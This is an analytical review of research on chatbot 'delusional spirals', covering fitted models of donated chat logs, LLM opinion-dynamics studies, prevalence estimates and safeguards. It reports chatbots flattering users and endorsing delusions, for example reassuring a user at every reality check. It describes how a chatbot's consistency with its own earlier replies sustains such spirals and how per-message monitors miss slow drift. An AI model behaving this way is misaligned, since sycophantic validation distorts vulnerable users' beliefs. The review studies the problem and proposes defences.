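| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.08 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker but longer-lasting influence on users. The users' influence is certainly brief, but it is strong only before it can affect any message. At that point, the estimated strengths are 2.57 for users and 1.27 for chatbots. By the first message that either can influence, they have fallen to 0.59 and 0.53 log-odds, which are nearly equal. By the second, the chatbots' influence is greater, at 0.22 against 0.13.

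This pathway is also the least certain of the four. The 95% confidence interval for its average strength runs from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero, although the paper describes all four pathways as significant. The strength varies widely between people, and the fitted distribution, taken literally, implies that for about a quarter of users, a delusional message makes the chatbot less likely to endorse a delusion in its next reply.

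The chatbot's influence on itself is much better established, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.41. It is also by far the largest influence on average, at 1.08 log-odds, which nearly triples the odds of an endorsement. It exceeded 2 log-odds in about a quarter of messages, while the users' influence on themselves did so in 3%.

Part of that lead comes from how often the chatbots endorsed delusions. One delusional reply adds a total of 4.0 to the log-odds of delusion in the chatbot's later replies, while a delusional message from a user adds 3.0 to the log-odds for that user's later messages. The chatbots were therefore only somewhat more consistent than the users, but they sent delusional messages at nearly twice the rate, so the effect built up faster.

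### Agreement or consistency?

Most explanations of delusional spirals, including most formal models, rely on the chatbot's tendency to agree with the user. If the chatbot only agreed with the user, as in Chandra and colleagues' model, it would support the user's doubts as readily as the delusion. A chatbot strongly influenced by its own earlier messages would tend to keep endorsing the delusion even when the user had doubts.

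Once a spiral is under way, the chatbot's own earlier replies can sustain it with little deference to the user. Based on the fitted averages, if both parties have endorsed a delusion in every message for a long time, the chatbot's next reply has a 90% chance of endorsing it too. That chance would be 81% if the user's messages had no influence, but only 14% if the chatbot's earlier replies had none.

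Sycophancy could still explain the chatbot's first endorsement. After that, its tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies may sustain the spiral more than new deference to the user does. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel. This explanation would fit the case of Allan Brooks, who got reassurance every time he asked for a reality check. A chatbot that only deferred to him might have taken some of those questions as a cue to agree that something was wrong.

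Developers usually want chatbots to be consistent with themselves, and researchers are working on ways to make them more consistent. But consistency can preserve a delusion as easily as a correct answer.

### Would such a spiral keep itself going?

The fitted model can also be compared with the tipping-point models. The calculation below replaces individual messages with their average effect, so its results are rough.

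With the average coefficients, a chatbot whose user endorses the delusion in every message ends up endorsing it in about 80% of its replies. If the user then stops for good, the rate slowly falls to about 11%. It is still around 50% six replies later and takes about fifteen replies to drop below 25%. The chatbot's consistency greatly prolongs the spiral, but the spiral fades unless the user keeps endorsing the delusion.

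For some users, the spiral might not fade. The strength of the chatbot's influence on itself varies between people, with a standard deviation of 0.39. At one standard deviation above the average, which about one person in six would exceed, the model has two resting points even if the user never endorses the delusion. The chatbot settles at about 14% if it starts below 44%, and at about 90% if it starts above. This resembles the double well in the section on tipping points, but it is in the chatbot's replies rather than the user's belief. Real conversations would cross the 44% line fairly often by chance, because the store mostly reflects the last few replies. Starting a new conversation resets the store to zero in this model, but the model doesn't account for a chatbot's memory feature.

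### How far the logs can show cause

The model measures whether earlier messages predict later ones, which can happen without influence. The most important other possible cause is the topic. A person might discuss a theory of physics in one conversation and dinner in the next. The model's baselines differ between people but not between conversations, so it attributes the difference between those two conversations to influence.

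Suppose, for example, that a chatbot endorses a delusion in 50% of its replies in half of the conversations and in 2% of its replies in the other half, and that no reply affects another. Across all conversations, the chance of an endorsement is then 48% after a reply that contained one and 18% after a reply that did not. That difference is 1.4 log-odds, more than the 0.95 that the fitted model attributes to the chatbot's previous reply. A topic that comes and goes within a conversation would also produce the gradual decay. Some, perhaps much, of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself may therefore only reflect what the conversation was about. The same problem affects the other three pathways.

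The automatic labels are another problem. In checks on 560 messages, the language model's labels matched the view of most human readers 78% of the time. The language model also read the three preceding messages when it labelled each one. If a delusional exchange in those messages made it more likely to find a delusion in the next, neighbouring labels would agree more than the messages do, and the analysis would wrongly count this as influence over a few messages.

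The labels may also fail to separate the chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies from its agreement with the user. A user who writes "go on, what happens next?" hasn't endorsed anything, but clearly wants more. If the chatbot then continues the delusion, the model attributes this to the chatbot's earlier replies, although a tendency to please the user might explain it equally well. Researchers could separate the two by replacing one delusional reply with a neutral one in copies of the donated conversations, which wouldn't expose anyone to a delusion.

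All 19 people reported harm, so the logs include no one who shared a strange idea with a chatbot, received the same encouragement and dismissed it. Chatbots might influence such people much less. More messages from the same 19 people wouldn't fix this, and estimates of how much people differ would still rest on 19 cases. The sample also can't show whether these people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

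Mehta and colleagues suggest a position between the two camps. They cite earlier research in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher on a measure of delusional ideas than the average patient in hospital with psychosis. The patients differed in being more preoccupied with their ideas, more convinced of them and more distressed by them. A person could therefore bring an odd but harmless idea to a chatbot, and the chatbot could keep their attention on it until it became harmful. In that case the rival view would be right about where delusions come from but wrong that the chatbot makes little difference.

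The logs are better evidence of how preoccupied people were than of how convinced they were, because they record only what people wrote. A user who asks for a recipe may still be certain that the chatbot is alive, and one who writes as its prophet may be partly playing. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after a conversation with Gemini, which his ChatGPT log would not contain.

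## How well do the equations predict conversations they were not fitted to?

Mehta and colleagues fitted their two-way model and a one-way version to the donated chat logs, then compared the two on the same messages. Their test accounts for the two-way model's extra parameters, but it doesn't show how well either model would predict a twentieth person's messages. With enough parameters, a model can fit chance details in its data, such as a careless reply or a user's bad morning, that won't recur in the next conversation.

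In held-out validation, researchers set some conversations aside, fit the equations to the rest and measure the prediction error on the ones they set aside. A closer fit can come with worse predictions, as Probine and colleagues found when they modelled discussions among 30 language-model agents. One version of their equations uses a few shared numbers to set how much the agents influence each other, while another gives every connection between two agents its own weight. When Llama 3.1 agents discussed climate change, the separate weights lowered the error on the discussions used for fitting by 3%, but raised the error in predicting the group's average opinion in new discussions by 24%.

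An equation can also predict next-turn beliefs accurately without explaining how they change, because beliefs usually change little from one turn to the next. Suppose that users' beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and that each belief changes by about 2 points per turn. Predicting no change then accounts for 99% of the variation in next-turn beliefs but none of the movement between turns.

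Pokharel and Dantu avoid this problem by scoring predictions of the change from one round to the next. They use R², which compares an equation's squared errors with those from always guessing the average change. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means they are worse.

### Four studies of language models talking to each other

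Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, gave two copies of a language model opinions on a statement, such as that vaccinations are necessary for public health, and had them argue for five rounds. They did this with six models and twelve statements. After each round, they asked each copy how far it agreed with the statement, leaving the question out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect what followed. Their equation for the change in a copy's opinion adds up four pulls:

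- towards the other copy's opinion (interaction)
- towards the model's default opinion on the topic (topic bias)
- towards the answer "agree", whatever the statement (agreement bias)
- for the copy that speaks second, towards the first speaker's opening opinion (anchoring bias)

This agreement bias is a tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. It is narrower than a tendency to side with the user, so a model can be free of it and still be sycophantic. Brockers and colleagues detected it by asking models about both a statement and its negation. It was strong in Llama 3.1 8B, negative in Qwen2.5 7B and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast.

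In all six models, the topic bias by itself explained more of the movement than any other pull, and interaction usually came second. Most of the movement happened in the first round or two. Brockers and colleagues checked the fit with leave-one-out validation, which predicts each observation from an equation fitted to the others. They compared the result with a forecast of no change and with a noise ceiling, the most that any equation could explain given how much discussions with identical setups vary. Leave-one-out prediction is easier than predicting a new topic, because the equation already includes a default opinion estimated from other discussions of the same statement.

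The researchers also changed the default opinion directly, by training copies of the Mixtral model on Telegram messages about climate change. They gave each copy messages expressing a different opinion, and the opinion it drifted towards shifted in the same direction. This is better evidence that the topic bias reflects something in the model than a good fit is.

Probine and colleagues tested eight equations on discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a pull towards a shared default opinion cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion in new discussions by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and 56–66% for Qwen3. For Gemma 3, it made predictions slightly worse on climate change but improved them on the other two topics. Adding stubbornness, a pull towards an agent's own initial opinion, helped little, and its fitted weight never exceeded 0.04.

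The 88% partly reflects the choice of measure. The default pull, which all agents share, moves the group's average, whereas stubbornness mainly keeps the agents apart. Including the pull barely improved predictions of how spread out their opinions were. The scoring program compares each post with two reference texts, and if it tends to score typical posts on one side of neutral, the pull might come from the scoring. Each model and topic had only eight held-out starting configurations.

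An equation that leaves out interaction between agents gave the lowest error for several combinations of model and topic. In those cases, researchers could predict the group's opinions about as well if they ignored everything the agents said to each other.

Pokharel and Dantu's hidden anchor also pulls the model towards an opinion it already has, but each copy of the model has its own anchor. They fitted the equation to two runs of a medical case and used it to predict a third run of the same case.

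| R² for changes in opinion | Anchor equation, runs used for fitting | Anchor equation, new runs | DeGroot averaging, new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

On the runs used for fitting, the anchor seemed to explain most of the movement in all three models. On new runs, it explained nearly half for Llama, but for gpt-oss its squared errors were almost twice those from guessing the average change. Simple averaging did better for gpt-oss but explained only 13% of the variation.

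The anchors were about equally strong in all three models and differed mainly in position. Llama's anchors lay well outside the range of its first answers in 92% of runs, while the other two models' anchors usually lay close to the range of their own first answers. A strong anchor didn't make a model more accurate. Llama's groups ended on the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the others.

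He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, found more support for the classical equations. Five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, and a program scored the sentiment of each message. The Friedkin–Johnsen equation roughly described the opinions of four of the five models and fitted Mistral Large worst.

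This is the weakest of the four tests. He and colleagues judged the fit only on the discussions they had used to estimate the weights. They also compared models by their total error, which is automatically small when opinions hardly move. In each round, they prompted the agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to an instruction to average.

### Why the results differ

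Some of the disagreement comes from how the agents got their first opinions. Brockers, Probine and their colleagues assigned them, so an agent might have to argue against vaccines even though it was trained to favour them. When the agent drifts back, the drift is treated in the equation as a pull towards a default opinion. In Pokharel and Dantu's experiment, each copy started from a diagnosis it had made itself. If that first answer is already close to the default, a pull towards the default is almost the same as a pull towards the first answer, which is the Friedkin–Johnsen equation. That seems to be the case for gpt-oss.

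He and colleagues chose a topic on which the models should have no strong default opinion, so their test was unlikely to reveal one. Their numbers are also closer to Probine's than their conclusions are. When all five agents ran on the same model, the average susceptibility was between 0.82 and 0.98, so the initial opinion had a weight of only 2–18%. With such a small weight, the Friedkin–Johnsen equation is nearly the same as DeGroot averaging.

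None of these studies has human participants, so they don't estimate how far a chatbot's reply moves a person. Their agents also argue as equals, whereas a chatbot is supposed to serve its user. The finding most likely to carry over to human-AI conversations is the pull towards a default opinion. That pull could protect someone who asks about vaccines, but a model has no default opinion on whether a particular user's manager wants her out of the team.

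### Where the Bayesian model's sycophancy rate comes from

The Bayesian model describes a user and a chatbot, but Chandra and colleagues did not fit its settings to conversations. They call them arbitrary but plausible. Only the sycophancy rate π has an empirical source. They take a rough value of 50–70% from SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's answers to maths and medical questions.

The rate of flips under challenge differs from π, which covers every reply, including replies to users who mention only mild doubt. A benchmark's total may also combine several challenges, which makes it higher than the rate for a single reply, and it may count justified changes of position as pandering.

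Other differences could make the benchmark figure too low rather than too high. For example, a chatbot can keep its verdict and still select facts that favour the user, which raises π without causing a flip.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions provides another way to estimate π. In that experiment, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Suppose each consideration corresponds to one report in the simulation and users are as likely to be right as wrong. An impartial bot would then support them half the time. The fabricating bot's share of supporting reports is 0.5 + 0.5π, so a share of 62% implies a π of 0.24. The factual bot can find a supporting fact for only 74% of its sycophantic replies, so its share is 0.5 + 0.24π, which implies a π of 0.5.

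The next table gives the chance that a naive user who starts out 50% sure of the false claim ever becomes 99% sure of it, if the conversation goes on long enough. The figures follow from the simulation's rules.

| Source of π | Bot | π | Chance of a spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips under challenge | Fabricating | 0.5–0.7 | 31–40% |
| Flips under challenge | Factual | 0.5–0.7 | 6–10% |
| One-sided considerations | Fabricating | 0.24 | 12% |
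| One-sided considerations | Factual | 0.5 | 6% |

Depending on the source of π and the type of bot, the same simulation can therefore imply a spiral rate of 6% or 40%.

The same experiment also tests the equation for the naive user. With either bot and any π above zero, the equation predicts that naive users who lean in opposite directions will move apart on the log-odds scale, because each hears more support for her own side. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants instead moved closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The equation therefore predicted the wrong direction, at least for ordinary decisions and short conversations, and the equation for the informed user fits the result better.

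### How often do real conversations go wrong?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from users' conversations that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that small changes in method could change the figure a lot. Many of these people would have had symptoms without a chatbot.

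In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated a conversation as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief. They separately looked for signs that the user's view had actually been distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief.

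The medical records in which researchers found 28 cases of "AI psychosis" provide an independent estimate. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?"; Lee, 2026) reports that the records covered 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing distorted thinking in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered symptoms in only three who had none before. The true number of cases is probably higher, because a case appears only if someone mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down.

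| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that a distortion took hold | 0.048% of conversations |
| Lee | Psychotic symptoms that chatbot use made worse | 0.013% of mental health patients |

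The simulated rate of 31–40% is at least 400 times as high as any of these, but the rates have different denominators. Every simulated user discusses a claim she considers as likely to be true as false, for as long as it takes, whereas about 40% of conversations on Claude.ai are about software development. If one in ten real conversations concerned a doubtful claim, and one in fifty of those ran to 100 turns, a 31% spiral rate in those long conversations would amount to 0.06% of all conversations.

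*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that the median conversation in 19 donated logs from people who developed delusions had 14 messages, or about seven turns. A naive user who starts at 50% needs at least twelve agreeing replies to become 99% sure, so more than half of those conversations were too short for a simulated spiral. The average was about 82 messages because a few conversations were very long. A belief can also carry over from one conversation to the next, through the person or through a chatbot's memory feature.

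Several other differences could account for much of the gap:

- **Starting beliefs.** Most people begin by doubting an outlandish claim. A naive user who starts at 12% has only a 0.06% chance of a spiral, even with a bot that always supports her stated opinion.
- **Caution and outside evidence.** Real users may discount the chatbot's replies, forget them or ask someone else.
- **The severity of the belief.** A simulated user can spiral into any false belief. Someone who becomes 99% sure that her manager dislikes her may be wrong without showing any sign of psychosis.
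- **Missed cases.** People may act on a false belief without telling the chatbot, which is why Sharma and colleagues think their 0.048% is probably a lower bound.

The first two make the simulated rate too high. The last two mean that spirals in the simulation's sense could be much more common than the published rates suggest. Changing only the starting belief could bring the simulated rate down to the observed range, so a match between the two rates would be very weak evidence for the model.

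Rates per conversation are also a poor measure of each person's risk. If the 0.048% rate applied independently to every conversation, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have a 21% chance of at least one distortion taking hold. But the affected conversations are probably concentrated among a small number of users, so the typical person's risk would be far lower and a few people's far higher.

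Surveys of people who report harm can't fill this gap, because they leave out people who don't report it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) describes 185 accounts from users and people who know them. Delusions were involved in 102 of these accounts. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months among respondents who gave one. This suggests that tests may need to follow people for months, although the paper doesn't show when in that period the delusions began.

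Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with at least moderate potential to distort reality, most of the patterns they identified escalated as the conversation went on. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. The feedback models predict this. But choosing conversations that ended up distorted favours ones that escalated, so the result doesn't show how often a conversation that begins with a doubtful belief gets worse.

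### Why transcripts can't separate the causes

Researchers may not be able to tell why a belief grew, even from a perfect record of what both parties wrote. A parameter is identifiable if changing its value would change the data researchers can observe. Several of the models' parameters are not identifiable from transcripts alone.

Suppose two users' leans both start at 0.2 log-odds, or 55%, and grow by 3% per turn. The first user has a feedback gain of 0.10 and a return rate of 0.07, while the second has a gain of 0.04 and a return rate of 0.01. If a developer then halves the chatbot's mirroring, both gains halve. The first user's lean now shrinks by 2% per turn and reaches 51% after 100 turns. The second user's lean still grows by 1% per turn and reaches 63%. Because both leans grew at the same rate before the change, the original transcripts could not have shown which one would shrink.

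The two factors in the gain are also hard to separate. Researchers can estimate how far the chatbot echoes the user by comparing its messages with hers, but only if hers reflect what she believes. If she writes more boldly than she feels, the chatbot will seem to underplay her view.

When a chatbot closely mirrors its user, it is also hard to measure how susceptible she is. If it always states nearly the same opinion as hers, she has almost nothing to move towards, so a stubborn user and an easily persuaded one behave alike. For the same reason, Akbar and colleagues had to discard exchanges between agents who already nearly agreed.

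One experiment shows how much estimates of an agent's stubbornness depend on the data. The researchers gave each agent a known stubbornness, had the agents converse, and then estimated these settings from how the agents' beliefs changed. The estimates were in the correct order for all four language models, though usually too low. When the researchers switched off forgetting for GPT-5.4 mini, so that old evidence never faded, the agents converged and the share of usable exchanges fell from 76% to 12%. The typical error rose from about half of the true value to 1.4 times it.

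Akbar and colleagues worked under unusually good conditions. They had a log of every agent's belief before and after each message, and they knew the forgetting rate because they had set it. Pokharel and Dantu had to infer more. From a single run, they could estimate only the product of the anchor's strength and position, not each one separately. When they compared anchors from early and late rounds, they had too few rounds to tell real change from noise.

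In experiments with people, each quantity needs its own kind of variation:

| Quantity | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| User's susceptibility | Private ratings of her belief before and after replies whose position the researchers choose at random |
| Chatbot's mirroring | Replies to copies of one conversation that differ only in the user's stated confidence |
| User's return rate | Further ratings after hours or days without the chatbot |
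| Outside influence | The user's record of other people and sources she consulted |

Asking for a rating after every reply might make people more careful than usual. Researchers could check for this by asking some participants for ratings only at the beginning and end of the conversation.

### A fair forecasting test

A forecasting test would check whether an equation can predict later turns from early ones, which is how a developer might want to use it. Researchers would measure people's beliefs throughout a long conversation, fit each equation to the first 20 turns, and record its forecasts before looking at the rest. They would also leave some people out of the fitting entirely, to test whether the typical values predict the beliefs of someone new.

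Researchers should then compare the equation with three simple baselines. The first keeps the belief where it was at turn 20, and the second keeps changing it by the same amount per turn. The third uses the user's own earlier beliefs but not the chatbot's replies. This last baseline matters because Probine and colleagues' results show that an equation can predict opinions well without any influence between the parties.

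The table shows forecasts for a user whose lean starts at 0.2 log-odds and actually grows by 3% per turn, assuming perfect measurements.

| Forecast made at turn 20 | Turn 40 | Turn 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 59% | 59% |
| Constant drift | 63% | 73% |
| 3% growth | 66% | 98% |

The correct equation beats constant drift by only three percentage points at turn 40 but by 25 points at turn 100, so testing for compounding requires predictions many turns ahead.

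If each rating has a typical error of 0.3 log-odds, however, or about 7 percentage points near 50%, the first 20 turns would give this user's average drift with a standard error of 0.011 per turn, which is larger than the drift itself (0.008). Researchers could not tell from her ratings alone whether her belief was moving, let alone whether the movement was accelerating. They would have to combine data from many users to estimate typical values, and forecast the share of users who end up above some level of confidence instead of each person's path.

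Researchers would also have to keep collecting ratings from people who stop talking to the chatbot. If users leave when they begin to doubt it, those who remain at turn 100 will look as though the conversation convinced them.

Researchers could run a limited version of this test now with the donated logs. They could fit Mehta and colleagues' model to 18 people's logs, predict the nineteenth person's later messages, and repeat this with each person left out in turn. This would test how well the model predicts what people write, but it couldn't show what they believe.

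## Which safeguards do the models suggest, and do they work?

A safeguard can help even if nobody can predict what a particular user will believe. It can lower the feedback gain, raise the return rate or remove the constant push in the equation for small effects. The evidence for such measures is uneven. AI companies' published tests mostly measure whether a change makes the chatbot's replies less sycophantic, not what users come to believe.

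### Making the chatbot agree less

If the chatbot echoed the user half as much, the feedback gain would also halve. The easiest way to try this is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested four system prompts on eleven models using their benchmark, SYCON Bench. In its debate test, a model defends an assigned position while the user disagrees four times. One prompt told the model to reason as a third person called Andrew, and the paper reports that this reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8%. That figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that held its position for an average of 0.83 turns with an ordinary prompt and 4.02 with the Andrew prompt. The gain of 3.19 turns is 63.8% of the five-turn scale. The larger models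 already held their positions for more than four turns with the ordinary prompt, so they had little room to improve.

A direct instruction not to be sycophantic helped less. In the debates, nine of the eleven models gave way sooner with it than with the ordinary prompt, though some of the differences were tiny. The instruction did help when the user's question rested on a stereotype. None of the prompts made a clear difference when the question rested on a false assumption, the closest of the three tests to a user's false belief.

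Results with 2026 models are more encouraging. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight models to put accuracy first, the share of sycophantic conversations on their FIGS benchmark fell from 26–64% to 22% or less, and 93% of the remaining failures were mild. A developer would still have to test such a prompt in the finished product, because *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the ChatGPT app and the API.

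Training can change the chatbot's behaviour without an instruction. Anthropic reports that, in simulated conversations of dozens of exchanges, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a more targeted attempt. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations about personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all the guidance conversations, the rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

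Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations around common kinds of pushback, such as criticism of Claude's first assessment or a flood of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other topics. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

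Removing sycophantic examples from the training data is apparently not enough. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Blank and colleagues and by Engels and Nanda, in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic. Training can also reward the wrong replies. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that a reward model the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred ones that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions.

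### Adding evidence that the user did not choose

Many chatbots can retrieve documents before they answer. In the equations of *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reliable outside information moves the user towards the objective view, and the effect is stronger the more weight she gives to the cited sources. This works only if the choice of sources does not depend on what she already thinks.

Suppose that the chatbot retrieves only true facts but picks those that fit the user's lean. The evidence then grows with the lean, just as an echo does, and the total gain becomes

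a + k × b

where a is the ordinary feedback gain, k is the weight that the user gives to cited sources, and b measures how closely the selection follows her lean. With the symmetric settings used for the tipping-point examples, the threshold gain is 1. A chatbot with an ordinary gain of 0.8 would let a small lean fade. If selection adds 0.3, the gain is 1.1, and a user who leans slightly towards a false claim ends up 68% sure of it without reading a single false statement.

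Showing the sources the chatbot left out is a stronger remedy than adding more sources. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, the factual bot draws two true facts and reports whichever suits the user. The table shows how each fact would move a naive user already convinced of a false claim, in the steps used earlier, each of which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5.

| Facts shown to the user | Average movement |
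|---|---|
| The fact that the bot selects | 0.28 steps further into error |
| The fact that the bot leaves out | 0.68 steps back towards the truth |
| A fact chosen at random | 0.20 steps back towards the truth |
| The selected fact and a random one | 0.08 steps further into error |
| Both of the facts that the bot drew | 0.40 steps back towards the truth |

The omitted fact is worth more than three times as much as a random one, because the bot leaves out a contrary fact whenever it can. A retrieval system could use this by searching before it sees the user's opinion, then reporting the best evidence both for and against her view.

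Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle and Rathje and colleagues' experiment on one-sided facts both support the principle, although neither tested a retrieval system.

Presenting contrary evidence has drawbacks too. Giving equal space to both sides of a settled question would make a false claim look more plausible than it is. Mehta and colleagues also note, citing earlier clinical work, that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. In bounded-confidence models, people stop listening to positions too far from their own, which may be one reason.

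### Recovering after a bad reply

A chatbot that rarely starts a spiral might still continue one, because its own earlier replies strongly influence its later ones. To test this, Anthropic gives a new model part of a real conversation with an older model, as if the new model had written the replies, and grades what it writes next.

In Anthropic's tests of possible sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not filtered the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction, and the true recovery rates could be higher. The ranking is still informative because Opus 4.5 recovered least often, even though it did very well on sycophancy in conversations it handled from the start.

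Opus 4.5 recovered far better in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where it responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. A model can therefore break with its earlier replies, at least when the danger is obvious. The danger is less obvious when a chatbot has spent twenty turns praising someone's theory of physics.

The improvement in Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that training can also help models recover from sycophancy, because Anthropic measured it on conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic. In one of these, a user asked whether her text messages were clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its answer when she pushed back. Opus 4.7 told her that the messages were not clingy, but that she had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic graded only the new reply, so the results don't show whether a model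 that corrects itself once keeps doing so when the user objects.

### Fresh conversations and limited memory

Starting a new conversation removes the chatbot's earlier replies. In the model fitted to the donated logs, this can cut the chance that the next reply endorses a delusion from about 80% to 7%, if the user doesn't bring the delusion up. This effect is only inferred from the fitted equations. The user also keeps her belief, so she may state it in her first message.

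The evidence on stored profiles is more direct. In Jain and colleagues' study, they raised agreement more than any other kind of history. Deleting the profile should reverse that rise, though the study measured the chatbot's replies, not users' beliefs.

If a new conversation begins with a summary of the old one, the false premise can return with it. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a programmer who told a chatbot he would return to a framework later but needed to get away from it today. The chatbot agreed warmly, then listed returning to the framework later among the things to avoid. When Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, none noticed the reversal without help. This was one exchange, scored by one person, but it suggests that having a second model check a summary might not be much protection.

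Forgetting also discards useful context. Opus 4.7 could give its answer about the text messages only because it had the earlier conversation. A compromise would be to carry over what the user reported and drop the chatbot's verdicts on it. In the example of the manager, the new conversation would include the missed invitation and the curt reply in the corridor, but not the chatbot's remark that she was perceptive to notice a pattern.

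### What users can do

Users can weaken the loop by giving less weight to a chatbot's agreement, and *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* advises them to avoid conversations driven by flattery. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes may not weaken the loop, because a user who trusts every reply less also gives less weight to corrections. A warning based on the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation would instead tell people that a chatbot's agreement is weak evidence and its disagreement is stronger. Even this warning might fail if people don't recognise the bias, as in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

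A user can also test whether the chatbot is echoing her. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* proposes that she start several separate conversations from genuine doubt, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the chatbot supplies evidence for whichever side she leans towards, it is probably echoing her. One conversation each way is too few, because a chatbot that answered at random would match her lean both times in a quarter of tests. With three conversations each way, it would match her lean in all six in only one of 64 tests. The conversations are separate only if the chatbot's memory is turned off beforehand.

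Asking a question neutrally avoids giving the chatbot an opinion to echo. Allan Brooks got a sceptical answer from Gemini this way. But asking the same model five times doesn't provide five independent pieces of evidence, because the answers share whatever errors its training left.

Breaks give a belief time to fade. Suppose each day of heavy use adds 0.5 log-odds to a user's belief, and she loses 20% of those log-odds every night. Her belief at the end of a day's use levels off at 2.5 log-odds, or 92%. If she uses the chatbot every other day, it levels off at 1.4, or 80%.

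In the tipping-point model, the value of a break depends on what the user would believe without the chatbot. The sceptic in the earlier example would settle at 20% on her own, but a bad week and a chatbot with a gain of 3 left her at 86%. Away from the chatbot, her belief falls below the dividing line of 67% in about a third of a time unit, or two to three days if the unit is a week. If she then returns and starts a new conversation, the chatbot amplifies her doubts instead. A user who would settle at 50% on her own gets no lasting benefit. A break brings her close to 50% but never below it, so at a gain of 2 she climbs back to 90% when she returns. These predictions come only from the model's equations.

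### A running score for the whole conversation

A monitor that checks one message at a time flags replies that are clearly harmful on their own. A slow drift may not produce such a reply for a long time. A running score can catch the drift by adding up small problems, with older ones gradually counting less.

Suppose that a classifier rates each reply from 0, for no unsupported agreement, to 1, for full endorsement of a false belief. The monitor keeps 90% of the old score on each turn and adds the new rating:

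new score = 0.9 × old score + rating of the new reply

The single-message check raises an alarm at a rating of 0.8, and the running score raises one at 1.5. In the first of two invented conversations, the rating rises by 0.02 per turn. In the second, the chatbot flatters the user heavily on turn 5 and behaves well otherwise.

| Turn | Slow drift: rating | Slow drift: running score | One lapse: rating | One lapse: running score |
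|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 1.57 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 2.42 | 0 | 0.12 |

The running score triggers an alarm on turn 15, when the latest reply is only half as bad as the single lapse in the other conversation. The single-message check would not trigger one until turn 40. The single lapse triggers neither alarm, and its effect on the running score fades.

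The rate of forgetting determines which drifts the monitor can catch. If every reply rated 0.1, the score would level off at 1.0 and never trigger the alarm. A monitor that kept 95% of the old score per turn would raise the alarm on turn 28, but old mistakes would also affect its score for longer. Because recent replies count most, the score can also distinguish conversations with the same total that develop differently, a pattern that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found in its tests.

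### How companies handle long conversations

In 2025 OpenAI said its safeguards could fall short in long conversations. That September, it began testing a system that can move a sensitive conversation to a more careful model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying this routing "happens on a per-message basis". If the router judges each message without the earlier ones, it could miss a slow drift, but Turley did not say how much of the conversation it reads.

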